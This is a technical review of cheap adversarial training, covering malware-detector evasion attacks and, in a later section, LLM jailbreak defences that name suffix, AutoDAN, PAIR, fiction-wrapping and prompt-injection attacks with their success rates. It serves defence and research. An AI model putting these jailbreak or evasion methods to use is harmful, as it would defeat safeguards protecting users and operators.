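A defender can get more from the same work by making programs that each fool several detectors, or can reduce the work by running a strong attack for less time or letting it change less of the file. Dropping the requirement that the attacked program still runs saves more work. With language models, where the attack is a piece of text, the defender can train on shorter attacks or directly change the numbers the model computes from text. How well these shortcuts work depends largely on how closely the resulting examples resemble the attack they replace.

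### Fewer passes and smaller changes

Lucas and colleagues (2023) trained a malware detector on shortened attacks and tested it on long ones. Their dataset, VTFeed, contains 278,316 Windows programs that VirusTotal first received in 2020. They counted a program as malicious if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did, excluding those in between. They further trained a MalConv detector already trained on this data, making new attacks against its current version for every batch.

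The attacks were the three described earlier: in-place randomisation (IPR), displacement and Kreuk. In the tests, each attack could make up to 200 passes over a program. In training, IPR and displacement stopped after 1, 3, 5 or 10 passes. Kreuk is fast enough to run in full, so Lucas and colleagues instead limited how much it could enlarge a file. The limit was 1% for their main Kreuk-trained detector, while the test attacks could add up to 5%. They compared 13 training set-ups at three stages of training.

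The table shows the best result for each attack when the detector trained on a cheaper version of the same attack.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after training | Version used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 5% | 10 passes |
| IPR | 26% | 6% | 10 passes |
| Kreuk | 84% | 30% | 1% file growth |

Training on single-pass examples gave most of the gain against displacement. It cut the success rate of the 200-pass attack to 30%, compared with 16% for three passes, 13% for five and 9% for ten. These figures appear to be averages over the three stages of training, which would explain why the ten-pass figure is above the best case of 5%. A single-pass example took 28 seconds to make, and a ten-pass example took 101 seconds.

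This is because most displacement attacks on the original detector succeed on their first pass. IPR builds up more slowly because it combines four kinds of instruction edit over successive passes, so longer training attacks helped more against it. Training with one pass cut its success rate to 18%, and training with ten passes cut it to 7%. As the detectors became more robust, nearly all the training attacks ran to their limit, so many of the later examples probably failed to evade the detector.

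Limiting file growth also worked. Detectors trained on displacement examples with 1% growth missed 20% of displacement attacks across all sizes, compared with 16% for detectors trained on all sizes. For the Kreuk attack, training on the weaker examples worked better than training on all three sizes, which caused the collapse in ordinary detection described earlier and left the attack succeeding 94% of the time.

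Most of the robustness came early. Displacement attacks succeeded 21% of the time after 10,000 batches (40,000 attacked programs) and 14% of the time after 55,000 batches. The extra training mainly restored ordinary detection, raising the true positive rate from 89.8% to 94.8%.

Nobody has trained a detector on the full 200-pass attacks, so we can't say how much less robust a detector is when trained with the shortcut. Lucas and colleagues also warn against making many variants of a few programs, because a detector could memorise the bytes that no attack can change. They did not test this.

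### Attacks left out of training

Training on one attack sometimes protected against the others. The table gives attack success rates from the 2023 experiments and the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives at the end of training. The displacement and IPR rows use ten-pass examples.

| Training attack | Displacement | IPR | Kreuk | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
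| Displacement | 10% | 13% | 55% | 94.6% |
| IPR | 82% | 7% | 89% | 95.2% |
| Kreuk, 1% growth | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90.1% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on one attack helped against others that make similar changes. Displacement and Kreuk both insert a block of bytes chosen to look benign, and training on either one helps against the other. Displacement also rearranges code, as IPR does, and training on displacement halved IPR's success. Training on IPR, which inserts no block, did almost nothing against the attacks that do. Longer training attacks also helped. Training on one pass of displacement barely affected Kreuk's success, whereas training on ten passes cut it to 55%.

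The detector in the last row trained on equal shares of the three attacks, with IPR and displacement limited to five passes. It resisted displacement and IPR slightly less well than the specialised detectors, but had no comparable weak spot. Lucas and colleagues also tested it on malware modified by a separate tool, which makes unfamiliar changes such as renaming and adding file sections. It caught 49% of this malware, while the original detector caught 23%.

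Protection against unseen attacks also depends on the detector. AvastNet reads only the first 512 kilobytes of a file, so inserted bytes make up a larger share of its input. In the 2024 follow-up, Kreuk attacks that enlarged the file by 5% still succeeded against AvastNet 99% of the time after displacement training.

Adversarial examples made with less computation still have to target a weakness in the detector. Lucas and colleagues trained other detectors on the same kinds of edits chosen at random. Training on random displacement cut the success rate of real displacement attacks only from 90% to 78%, while training on five-pass attacks that followed the detector's gradient cut it to 13%. Training on random appended bytes cut the Kreuk attack's success rate from 84% to 79%, and training on random IPR edits had no effect on the IPR attack's success. Choosing edits at random also saved little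 time, since targeting the displacement and Kreuk attacks added only 12% to 20% to the time needed to make them. Random IPR edits took longer to make than targeted ones, 478 seconds against 132.

### Cutting the attack to a single step

The extreme case is an attack with one gradient step. As described earlier, image networks trained this way can learn to resist only that single step. *RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in malware models and a way to reduce it. The task was attribution, which means identifying the hacking group that made a piece of malware, and the data were 6,360 programs from 18 groups. The attacker could alter only parts of a file that can change without breaking it, such as the unused space between sections.

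| Training | Accuracy on unmodified malware | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 1.7% | not given |
| Single-step | 87.9% | 10.3% | 2,707 minutes |
| Four-step PGD | 89.6% | 36.9% | 4,965 minutes |
| RoMA, single-step | 91.0% | 80.1% | 2,379 minutes |

RoMA keeps a pool of 50 perturbation patterns that many programs share. For each program, a small network picks one pattern and applies it, and a single gradient step then improves both the attacked program and the pattern. Later programs reuse the improved pattern, so gradient steps accumulate across the training set, much as in universal adversarial training. RoMA also adds two loss terms. One pulls together the model's internal representations of a group's clean and attacked malware, and the other keeps the predictions for the two versions similar.

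Removing the shared patterns reduced accuracy under attack to 14.2%, while keeping them and removing both extra loss terms reduced it to 51.1%. The patterns therefore account for most of the gain, though they work much better with the extra terms. The only other attack tested was a standard one that barely reduced even the plain single-step model's accuracy, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of robustness to attacks designed against RoMA. In attribution, unlike in detection, every class gets attacked, so traces of an attack don't reveal the class.

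### Dropping the requirement that the program runs

Most of the computing time for IPR and displacement goes to keeping the program intact. Lucas and colleagues noticed that training on displacement or Kreuk seemed to teach detectors to rely less on small groups of bytes that disproportionately affect the score. If so, the modified programs used for training don't need to work.

Their first method, Greedy, looks for the bytes that influence the detector most. It scores them with Integrated Gradients, a standard way of dividing a model's output among its inputs:

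$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the detector's score, $x$ is the program and $x'$ is a neutral starting point, an empty file. The formula adds up how strongly the score responds to input $i$ along the path from the empty file to the program. MalConv represents each byte by eight numbers, so Greedy sums the eight scores for each byte. It then changes each of the top 1% of bytes to the value that most misleads the detector, which almost certainly breaks the program.

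Training on these broken programs reduced the success rate of the displacement attack from 90% to 67%, of IPR from 26% to 22%, and of Kreuk from 84% to 54%, although training included none of these attacks. But the true positive rate fell from 96% to 86%, the largest drop among the methods the 2023 paper recommends comparing. Changing 3% or 5% of the bytes worsened ordinary detection further and made the attacks more successful.

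### What GreedyBlock repaired

The 2024 paper by Lucas and colleagues set out to fix both the weak protection and the lost accuracy. GreedyBlock, the new method, makes four changes:

- It places the misleading bytes in one to five continuous blocks, as displacement and Kreuk do, instead of scattering them.
- It uses dropout, which randomly blanks out part of the network's input and internal values during training, so that the detector cannot rely on a few bytes.
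- It alters one program per batch instead of half the batch, which keeps most of the training data normal.
- It tries smaller changes, down to 0.25% of the file, and trains for up to three passes through the data instead of one.

For each altered program, GreedyBlock picks the most influential blocks and fills them with random bytes. It then improves the bytes for up to ten steps, stopping early if the detector misclassifies the program. It alters benign programs the same way, pushing them towards being classified as malicious, so the detector can't rely on a block of odd bytes as a sign of malware during training.

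The next table compares the most robust detector from each kind of training, judged by its worst result. The Displacement and Kreuk attacks could enlarge the file by 5%.

| Training | IPR | Displacement | Kreuk | True positive rate | Million CPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| IPR | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 29.5 |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 10.1 |
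| Kreuk | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 0.5 |
| All three attacks | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 15.0 |
| Greedy | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 0.2 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 0.9 |

Lucas and colleagues summarise this as 54% more robustness, 7% more accuracy and 91% less computation on average. The first two figures are percentage-point gains over the average of the five earlier methods, including Greedy. The third excludes Kreuk and Greedy training, which use less computation than GreedyBlock. A fairer comparison is with the detector trained on all three attacks. The most successful attack on that detector worked 33% of the time, compared with 17% for the most successful attack on the detector trained with GreedyBlock. The GreedyBlock detector also caught 5 percentage points more ordinary malware, and its training used 94% less computation, about 11 days on one processor.

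On AvastNet, where displacement training had left the detector vulnerable to Kreuk, no attack on the best GreedyBlock detector succeeded more than 12% of the time. That figure comes from the paper's table. The text gives a lower robustness figure, which would put the most successful attack at 29%. Lucas and colleagues also made 214 attacks that altered one to five bytes, to check that training on blocks had not made the detector vulnerable to tiny changes, and none evaded the GreedyBlock detector.

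The result probably makes GreedyBlock look slightly better than it is, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 detectors with different settings and reported the one that did best on the 100 malicious programs used for testing. It is also unclear which of the four changes mattered most. Detectors trained without altered programs had low robustness, so the altered programs are necessary. But all the altered programs used in training had their bytes changed in blocks, and no experiment scattered the changed bytes while keeping the other improvements.

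### Finding a robust detector without attacking every one

Training on faster attacks saves time, but the detectors still have to be tested against the slow ones, and attacking all 375 took several months. To shorten testing, Lucas and colleagues developed *robustness proxies*, quick measurements that predict how a detector will do against the slow attacks. Some measure how sharply the detector's score responds to changes in its input, on the theory that robust models respond more smoothly. Others are the true positive rate, the alarm threshold and the success rate of the five-second Kreuk attack.

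The researchers attack some of the detectors in full, fit a linear formula that predicts robustness from the proxies, and use it to rank the rest. In two trials, the predictions correlated with measured robustness at 0.92 and 0.91. In one trial, they first discarded every detector that caught less than 80% of ordinary malware. They then needed to run full attacks on only 69 detectors, including those used to fit the formula, and almost always found the best one.

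A third trial used the predictions to stop unpromising training early, which also saved about 40% of the training. Among the 12 detectors that were fully trained, predicted and actual robustness had a correlation of only 0.06. The proxies can weed out weak detectors but can hardly rank the strongest ones, so a defender should still attack several finalists. The formula also learns to predict robustness to particular attacks and may not predict robustness to others well.

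### When unrealistic examples help

GreedyBlock's success seems to contradict the finding, described earlier, that training on impossible feature vectors barely protected a malware detector against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues reported that finding in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, where they also tested text classifiers and detectors of botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers). Their results varied widely. The table gives accuracy under a realistic attack.

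| Task | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic examples contained obvious misspellings, while the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. Making four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap between them and the realistic ones. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples came from PGD, and none obeyed the rules that real traffic must follow, such as how the numbers of bytes and packets relate. They still worked as well as realistic examples, and they did less harm to ordinary detection on all three traffic datasets.

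Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the two kinds of change. If $\delta_r$ is the realistic change to an input and $\delta_u$ the unrealistic one, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\delta_r,\delta_u)=\frac{\delta_r\cdot\delta_u}{\lVert\delta_r\rVert\,\lVert\delta_u\rVert}$$

A similarity near 1 means that the realistic and unrealistic attacks push the input in almost the same direction. For botnet traffic, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97. The study also compared how far each attack moves an input relative to the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. For malware, the unrealistic changes pointed in different directions from the realistic ones and were much smaller.

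The text attacks were just as similar in direction, at 0.89 and 0.92, but the protection was only partial, so direction is not the whole explanation. The misspelled examples clustered together, while the synonym attacks spread over regions the misspellings never reached. The size of the change seems to matter less, since PGD training gave full protection on two of the botnet datasets even though the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as PGD did.

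GreedyBlock fits this account. MalConv reads bytes, and a block of misleading bytes affects it in much the same way whether or not the surrounding program works. Displacement and Kreuk insert similar blocks, so broken programs can exploit the same weakness in the detector. The malware training that failed used feature vectors altered in combinations that no edit to a real program would produce. Unrealistic examples are therefore worth using when they copy the part of the attack that affects the model and cover the range of ways the attack can do so. A defender can check the first condition by making a few dozen working examples and measuring how similar the unrealistic ones are to them.

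### Shorter attack text for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. One common kind adds a suffix, often meaningless text, that a search algorithm has optimised. Longer suffixes tend to work better but take more computation to find. According to the theoretical result mentioned earlier, training on suffixes of length about $\sqrt{M}$ can be enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

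*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, by Fu, Ding and colleagues, proves this for a much simpler system than a real language model. The model reads $N$ examples of a linear relationship, each with $d$ input values and a correct answer, and has to predict the answer for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and can shift the inputs in each by a limited amount. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and the attacker uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the expected error satisfies

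$$\text{error}\;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. Doubling the attack length multiplies this term by 4, while doubling the training length divides it by 16. If $M_{\text{train}}=c\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, the term becomes $N^2/c^4$, which stays the same as the attack gets longer.

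The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model is a linear transformer with a single layer, which leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real one. The data follow a normal distribution, and training starts from a specially chosen point and runs indefinitely. It also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself is too hard to analyse. The added examples must not greatly outnumber the original ones. Finally, the result describes how a bound grows and hides the constants, so it doesn't mean that 11 tokens of training are enough for an attack of 120. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

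Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on five real models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model on optimised suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of every suffix attack by at least 30%, even at 120 tokens. For the attack method used in training, success rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with correlations above 0.7, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training.

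The relationship was less consistent for attack methods not used in training. For one unseen method, the correlation was about 0.7 on three of the models and zero on Llama-3-8B. Two other methods almost never succeeded after training, so their success rates varied too little to show a correlation. Attacks that don't use a suffix gave mixed results. The success rate of one that wraps the request in layers of fiction fell to 0% on the two models tested. PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, fell from 84% to 42% on Vicuna-7B after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

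The time saved was also moderate. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones. Even with shorter suffixes, every example still requires a computationally intensive search.

### Attacking the numbers behind the text

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Text can only change in jumps from one token to another, but the numbers can change smoothly, so gradient steps work as they do on images. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a small change to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and choose it to make a harmful answer more likely. The altered embeddings usually match no possible text. Their first method, CAT, trains the model with the objective

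$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $\delta$ the change to its embeddings, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ the harmful answer. The first part makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. The second uses ordinary questions $x_u$ and answers $y_u$ to keep the model useful. A second method, CAPO, drops the ordinary questions and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

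Making one of these examples takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimised suffixes. The whole training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, partly because it also used fewer examples. The examples are not necessarily weak, because an attacker who doesn't have to use real text has more freedom, and attacks on embeddings often succeed more easily than attacks in text.

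The table shows how often three text attacks succeeded against two of the five models, with 40 harmful requests in each test. GCG optimises a suffix and AutoDAN evolves more natural-looking prompts. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
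| Gemma, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |

Training on attacks that change embeddings can make a model robust to text attacks. The same training without attacks gave Gemma no robustness, so the attacks were responsible. Using one gradient step per attack instead of ten gave similar robustness but made the model slightly less useful. The protection was uneven, though, and PAIR still succeeded most of the time against Mistral-7B trained with CAT.

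Xhonneux and colleagues also found that models can learn the style of the training requests. This is similar to a detector learning to recognise the marks of an attack. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied when asked politely, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. It answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands in the test. The new models showed the same tendency to a lesser degree.

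*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory for why training on embedding attacks helps protect against text attacks. It again analyses linear transformers and proves an error bound that falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks to the embedding attacks and improves on CAT and CAPO at a comparable running time.

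Embedding training does worse against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of it on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Injections then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written injections. The differences are small, but the written injections worked at least as well as all six versions. They are also closer to real attacks, since an attacker who writes a web page has no access to the model's embeddings.

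### Choosing a cheaper attack

If the defender knows which attack to expect and has a tool to run it, shortening that attack is the safest way to save computation, because every example is still a real one. For displacement, one pass over each of 40,000 programs takes about 13 days on a single processor and gives a large part of the benefit. More passes are worth running when an attack builds up gradually, as IPR does. The file-growth limit can start at 1%. In either case, the computation saved by using random edits instead isn't worth the lost benefit.

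When a defender knows what an attack changes but can't make enough working examples, GreedyBlock is the better choice for detectors that read raw bytes. It takes about 11 days, less than even the short displacement run. For detectors that use computed features, the evidence for unrealistic examples is much weaker. The defender should first compare the direction of the unrealistic examples with that of a few working attacks, then keep those attacks for testing. If the directions differ, it is better to make a smaller number of working examples instead, such as the universal edits described earlier.

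When the defender can access a language model's weights, training on embedding attacks is the defence against jailbreaks that takes the least compute, and adding some written attacks is a sensible precaution. Training on short suffixes makes sense when suffix attacks are the main threat. For prompt injection, training on a fixed set of written examples is the first thing to try. In each case, the defender should test the model on harmless requests in the style of the training data and on harmful requests in a different style.

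When the attack is unknown, training on a variety of attacks helps more than putting more effort into any single one. The best detector trained only on displacement let through 71% of the strongest Kreuk attacks. A detector trained on five passes each of IPR and displacement, mixed with small Kreuk examples, let through no more than 33% of any tested attack.

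## Choosing which malicious examples to attack and how many to use

After choosing an attack, a defender must decide which malicious files to run it on. In the Windows data of Lucas and colleagues, displacement could modify 69,743 malicious files. Running the full attack once on each file would take more than a year on one processor, so most defenders can attack only some of them. The evidence on how to choose comes mainly from research on images, with some from Android and Windows malware. It supports spreading the attacks over many kinds of malware, but gives little support to elaborate ways of picking individual files.

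### Why defenders attack only malware

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked only malicious apps, since an honest author has no reason to disguise a harmless one. But in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) note that an attacker could flood a detector with harmless files that set off alarms until users stop trusting it, though they consider this less straightforward than evasion. A defender who worries about this attack has to attack benign files too, which leaves less computing time for the malicious ones.

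Attacking only malware tends to raise false alarms, because training also raises the scores of benign files that contain what the attack adds, as in the four-feature example. On the test set of Lucas and colleagues, the threshold allows 14 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.1%. If training pushes another 100 benign files over the threshold, the rate rises to 0.8%. To get back to 14 false alarms, the defender has to raise the threshold above the scores of those 100 files, and the detector then misses all malware that scores between the old threshold and the new one.

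An experiment on images suggests that the attacked class gains at the expense of the others. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the images of a different class in each. In all ten, the attacked class was more robust than when they attacked every class. For birds, accuracy under attack was 80% instead of 53%. This is likely because the network can assign doubtful images to the attacked class when no attacked images from other classes train it to do otherwise. In a malware detector, labelling doubtful files as malicious means more false alarms.

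The best protection is to train on many unmodified benign files that already contain the content the attack inserts. If the attack appends bytes, the defender can also append similar bytes to some benign files and keep the label "benign", which takes almost no computing time. This serves the same purpose as the altered benign programs in GreedyBlock, though nobody has tested how much appending these bytes reduces robustness.

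### Selecting the files

The following procedure combines steps from several studies. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. **Keep the malware that the attack can modify.** Leave out files with doubtful labels.
2. **Run the current detector and keep the files it catches.** A file that already evades the detector needs no disguise, but it should stay in the training data as ordinary malware. This step can remove a lot. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, a detector trained on the EMBER collection caught only 18,750 of 44,607 malicious programs before any attack.
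3. **Group the remaining files by malware family.** Where family labels are missing, run a short attack on a sample and group the files by which edits lower their scores most.
4. **Divide the budget.** Give every group a minimum number of attacks, then give more to groups where attacks often succeed or where a missed file would do the most harm.
5. **Run the attack and check the results.** Remove duplicates, unchanged files and programs that no longer work.
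6. **Label every attacked file as malicious.**
7. **Mix the attacked files with unmodified malware and benign files, and train.**
8. **Reset the alarm threshold.** Use benign files that were not in the training data, then measure how much unmodified malware the detector still catches.

Grouping by family matters because a detector can do very well on the families it was trained on and badly on others. In the same malware dataset study, a detector trained on 17 families caught 99.2% of test malware from those families, but only 27.5% of a more varied collection. A detector trained on the varied collection caught 87.7% of the malware from the 17 families. These figures are for unmodified malware, but training on attacked examples from only a few families would probably leave a similar weakness.

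The check in step 5 is also necessary. One of the five attack tools in the study produced the same output file for several different inputs 2,143 times in one collection. In another 443 cases, it returned the original program unchanged. A defender who counted all those files would have fewer distinct attacked examples than planned.

### Keeping the correct label

Automatic labelling can go wrong at step 6. Suppose a defender labels new files with an existing detector. An attacked file that fools this detector enters the training data as benign, and the new detector learns to let similar files through.

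*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measures how mislabelled attacked programs affect a decision-tree detector trained on them. The researchers added attacked programs amounting to 0.1% to 20% of the training data and varied the share with the wrong label. On the collection with 17 families, 26.1% of attacked test programs evaded the original detector. Adding correctly labelled attacked programs generally lowered this rate, and it still fell when 10% of them had the wrong label. With 20% or more mislabelled, evasion rose well above the original rate. When all the added programs were mislabelled, adding just 0.5% raised evasion to 92.8%.

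The more varied collection tolerated more labeling errors. The evasion rate fell from the original detector's 72.9% even when 20% of the added programs had the wrong label.

Ordinary tests on unmodified files would not have revealed the problem, because the detector trained with 0.5% mislabelled data had the same F1 score as the original, 0.996. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A defender should therefore copy each attacked file's label from the original malware and never relabel it by scanning the attacked file.

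The benefit of correct labels is less certain than the harm of wrong ones. The test programs came from the same attack tools as the training programs, and the researchers did not check whether the modified programs still worked.

### How far robustness spreads beyond the attacked files

If robustness stayed with the attacked files, a defender who could attack 10% of the malware would protect little else. Losch and colleagues tested this by splitting the training images into an attacked subset $A$ and an unattacked remainder $B$. They trained on both with the objective

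$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[w_A\,\mathbf 1_{x\in A}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;+\;w_B\,\mathbf 1_{x\in B}\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1_{x\in A}$ equals 1 for images in $A$ and 0 for all others, so the attack applies only to $A$. The weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ are normally both 1. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

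Robustness spread to classes that the training never attacked. Without adversarial training, accuracy under attack was almost 0%. Attacking only the car images raised it to 17.1% on the other nine classes, and attacking only the cat images raised it to 37.8%. Similarity between classes did not explain the pattern. Attacking bird images gave 56% accuracy on trucks, while attacking car images gave only 35%.

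Losch and colleagues also added a group of 2,500 rodent images to CIFAR-10 and attacked only those. Accuracy under attack on the ten original classes rose to 33.3%, although the rodents made up less than 5% of the training data. Nobody has tested whether malware behaves similarly, but if it does, attacking files that a tool can modify may also protect the roughly 42,000 malicious files in the Windows data that displacement and IPR could not handle.

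The next table shows the results when the attacked subset could include images from any class. Losch and colleagues ranked the images by difficulty and attacked the hardest ones.

| Share of CIFAR-10 attacked | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.1% | 91.9% |
| 20% | 59.1% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 69.0% | 89.2% |

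Attacking half the images gave 96% of the robustness gained by attacking all of them, and attacking a tenth gave about three quarters. Attacking half also came close to full robustness on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Spreading the attacks over all classes worked much better than concentrating them in one. Cat images also make up 10% of CIFAR-10, but attacking only cats during training gave 39.0% accuracy under attack across all classes, compared with 52.1% in the first row of the table. Attacking only deer also gave about 39%, and attacking any other single class did no better. For malware, this is a reason to attack some files from every family before attacking many files from one.

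These results are less encouraging for a malware defender because Losch and colleagues attacked the images in $A$ again in every pass through the data. With 5,000 images and 200 passes, that can mean a million separate attacks. The experiments therefore show that training can use a small set of original images, but not that one attacked version of each is enough.

How far robustness spread to other classes also depended on the size of the attack. With the allowed change halved, attacking a single class gave between 28% and 59% accuracy on the others. With it doubled, the range was 3% to 14%. Attacks on malware can change a large part of a file, so robustness may spread less there.

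### When to give the attacked part more weight

Losch and colleagues found that robustness can also carry over to another task. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, replaced its last layer with a small new classifier, and trained only that classifier on CIFAR-10. With the right weights, attacking 30% of the CIFAR-100 images made the CIFAR-10 classifier about as robust as attacking all of them. The results were similar when they moved from the 200-class ImageNet data to two other image collections.

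With ten of the 100 classes attacked and every image weighted equally, accuracy under attack on the new task was only 8%. Setting $w_A=|B|/|A|$, which gives the attacked and unattacked images equal total weight, raised it to 30%. The best results came from setting $w_A$ between two and ten times $|B|/|A|$. For ten attacked classes, each attacked image counted 18 times as much as an unattacked one.

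This extra weight lowered accuracy on the unattacked classes of the original task, both with and without an attack. In malware detection, the unattacked examples include all the benign files, so a similar loss would mean more false alarms. Heavy weighting makes sense for a defender training a general-purpose network for others to adapt, but equal weights are a safer start for a detector that will go straight into use.

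### Hard and easy examples

Losch and colleagues found that attacking the hardest images gave much more robustness than attacking the easiest, but choosing images at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest. They measured difficulty by the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions, averaged over its training. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. The hardest examples seem a natural choice when few can be attacked, since they lie near the decision boundary and an attack can easily push them across, but Losch and colleagues suggest that variety in the attacked data matters more than closeness to the boundary.

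Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, came to a less favourable view of hard examples. They gave each image a difficulty score

$$d(x)=\Pr\big(\bar L(x)<\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\bar L(x)$ is the average loss on the attacked image over the whole of training and $\tilde x$ is a random image from the same set. The hardest images have scores near 0 and the easiest have scores near 1.

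They then trained networks on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, using PGD attacks. With the easiest images, accuracy under attack on new images did not decline during training. With random images it declined late in training, and with the hardest images training failed. The network fitted the attacked training images but did badly on new ones (overfitting). An estimate of how sharply the network's output could change was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as on the easiest.

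Liu and colleagues also prove a version of this result for logistic regression. Their data fall into groups, and in group $k$ the centre of each class lies at a distance $r_k$ from the boundary, so a small $r_k$ means a hard group. If the model trains only on group $l$, its expected error under attacks of size $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

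Here $p_k$ is the share of the data in group $k$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The function $g(r_l)$ measures how closely the learned direction matches the one that separates the classes, and it is smaller when the training group is harder. Suppose the test data have $r_k=3$ and harder training data lower $g$ from 0.9 to 0.6. The error on unmodified inputs then rises from 0.3% to 3.6%, while the error under attacks of size 1 rises more, from 4.5% to 21%.

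The two studies are compatible because they used the hard examples differently. Losch and colleagues kept all the other images as unmodified training data, so the network still learned what typical members of each class look like, whereas Liu and colleagues removed them. Losch and colleagues also kept the version of the network that was most robust on held-out images, which has the same effect as stopping training before overfitting does much damage. When Liu and colleagues added images in order from easy to hard and stopped training early in the same way, the harder images helped too.

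The definition of difficulty probably matters too. Liu and colleagues noticed that some of their hardest images were ambiguous or had the wrong label. When a cat is mislabelled as a dog and the network confidently predicts "cat", the loss is high but the entropy of the prediction is low. Selecting examples with high entropy therefore avoids some of the labelling errors that selecting by high loss would collect.

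Malware datasets contain such errors too, because their labels usually come from antivirus products that sometimes disagree. A defender should remove disputed files first and then choose at random within each family. Giving less weight to files that remain very hard to fit may also help. With one fast training method, lowering the weight of hard examples raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 46.2%. Liu and colleagues note that a method that gave hard examples more weight later proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

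### Data pruning

Data pruning goes further than attacking a subset, because it drops the other examples from training altogether. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested two methods that choose a new subset every 20 passes. Adv-GRAD-MATCH looks for a subset $S$, with a weight $w_i$ for each example, whose training gradient is close to that of the full dataset $D$:

$$\min_{S,\,w}\;\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in S} w_i\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-\nabla_\theta L_D(\theta)\Big\rVert$$

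Both gradients come from attacked images. Adv-GLISTER instead chooses the subset that should give the lowest loss on attacked images from a separate validation set.

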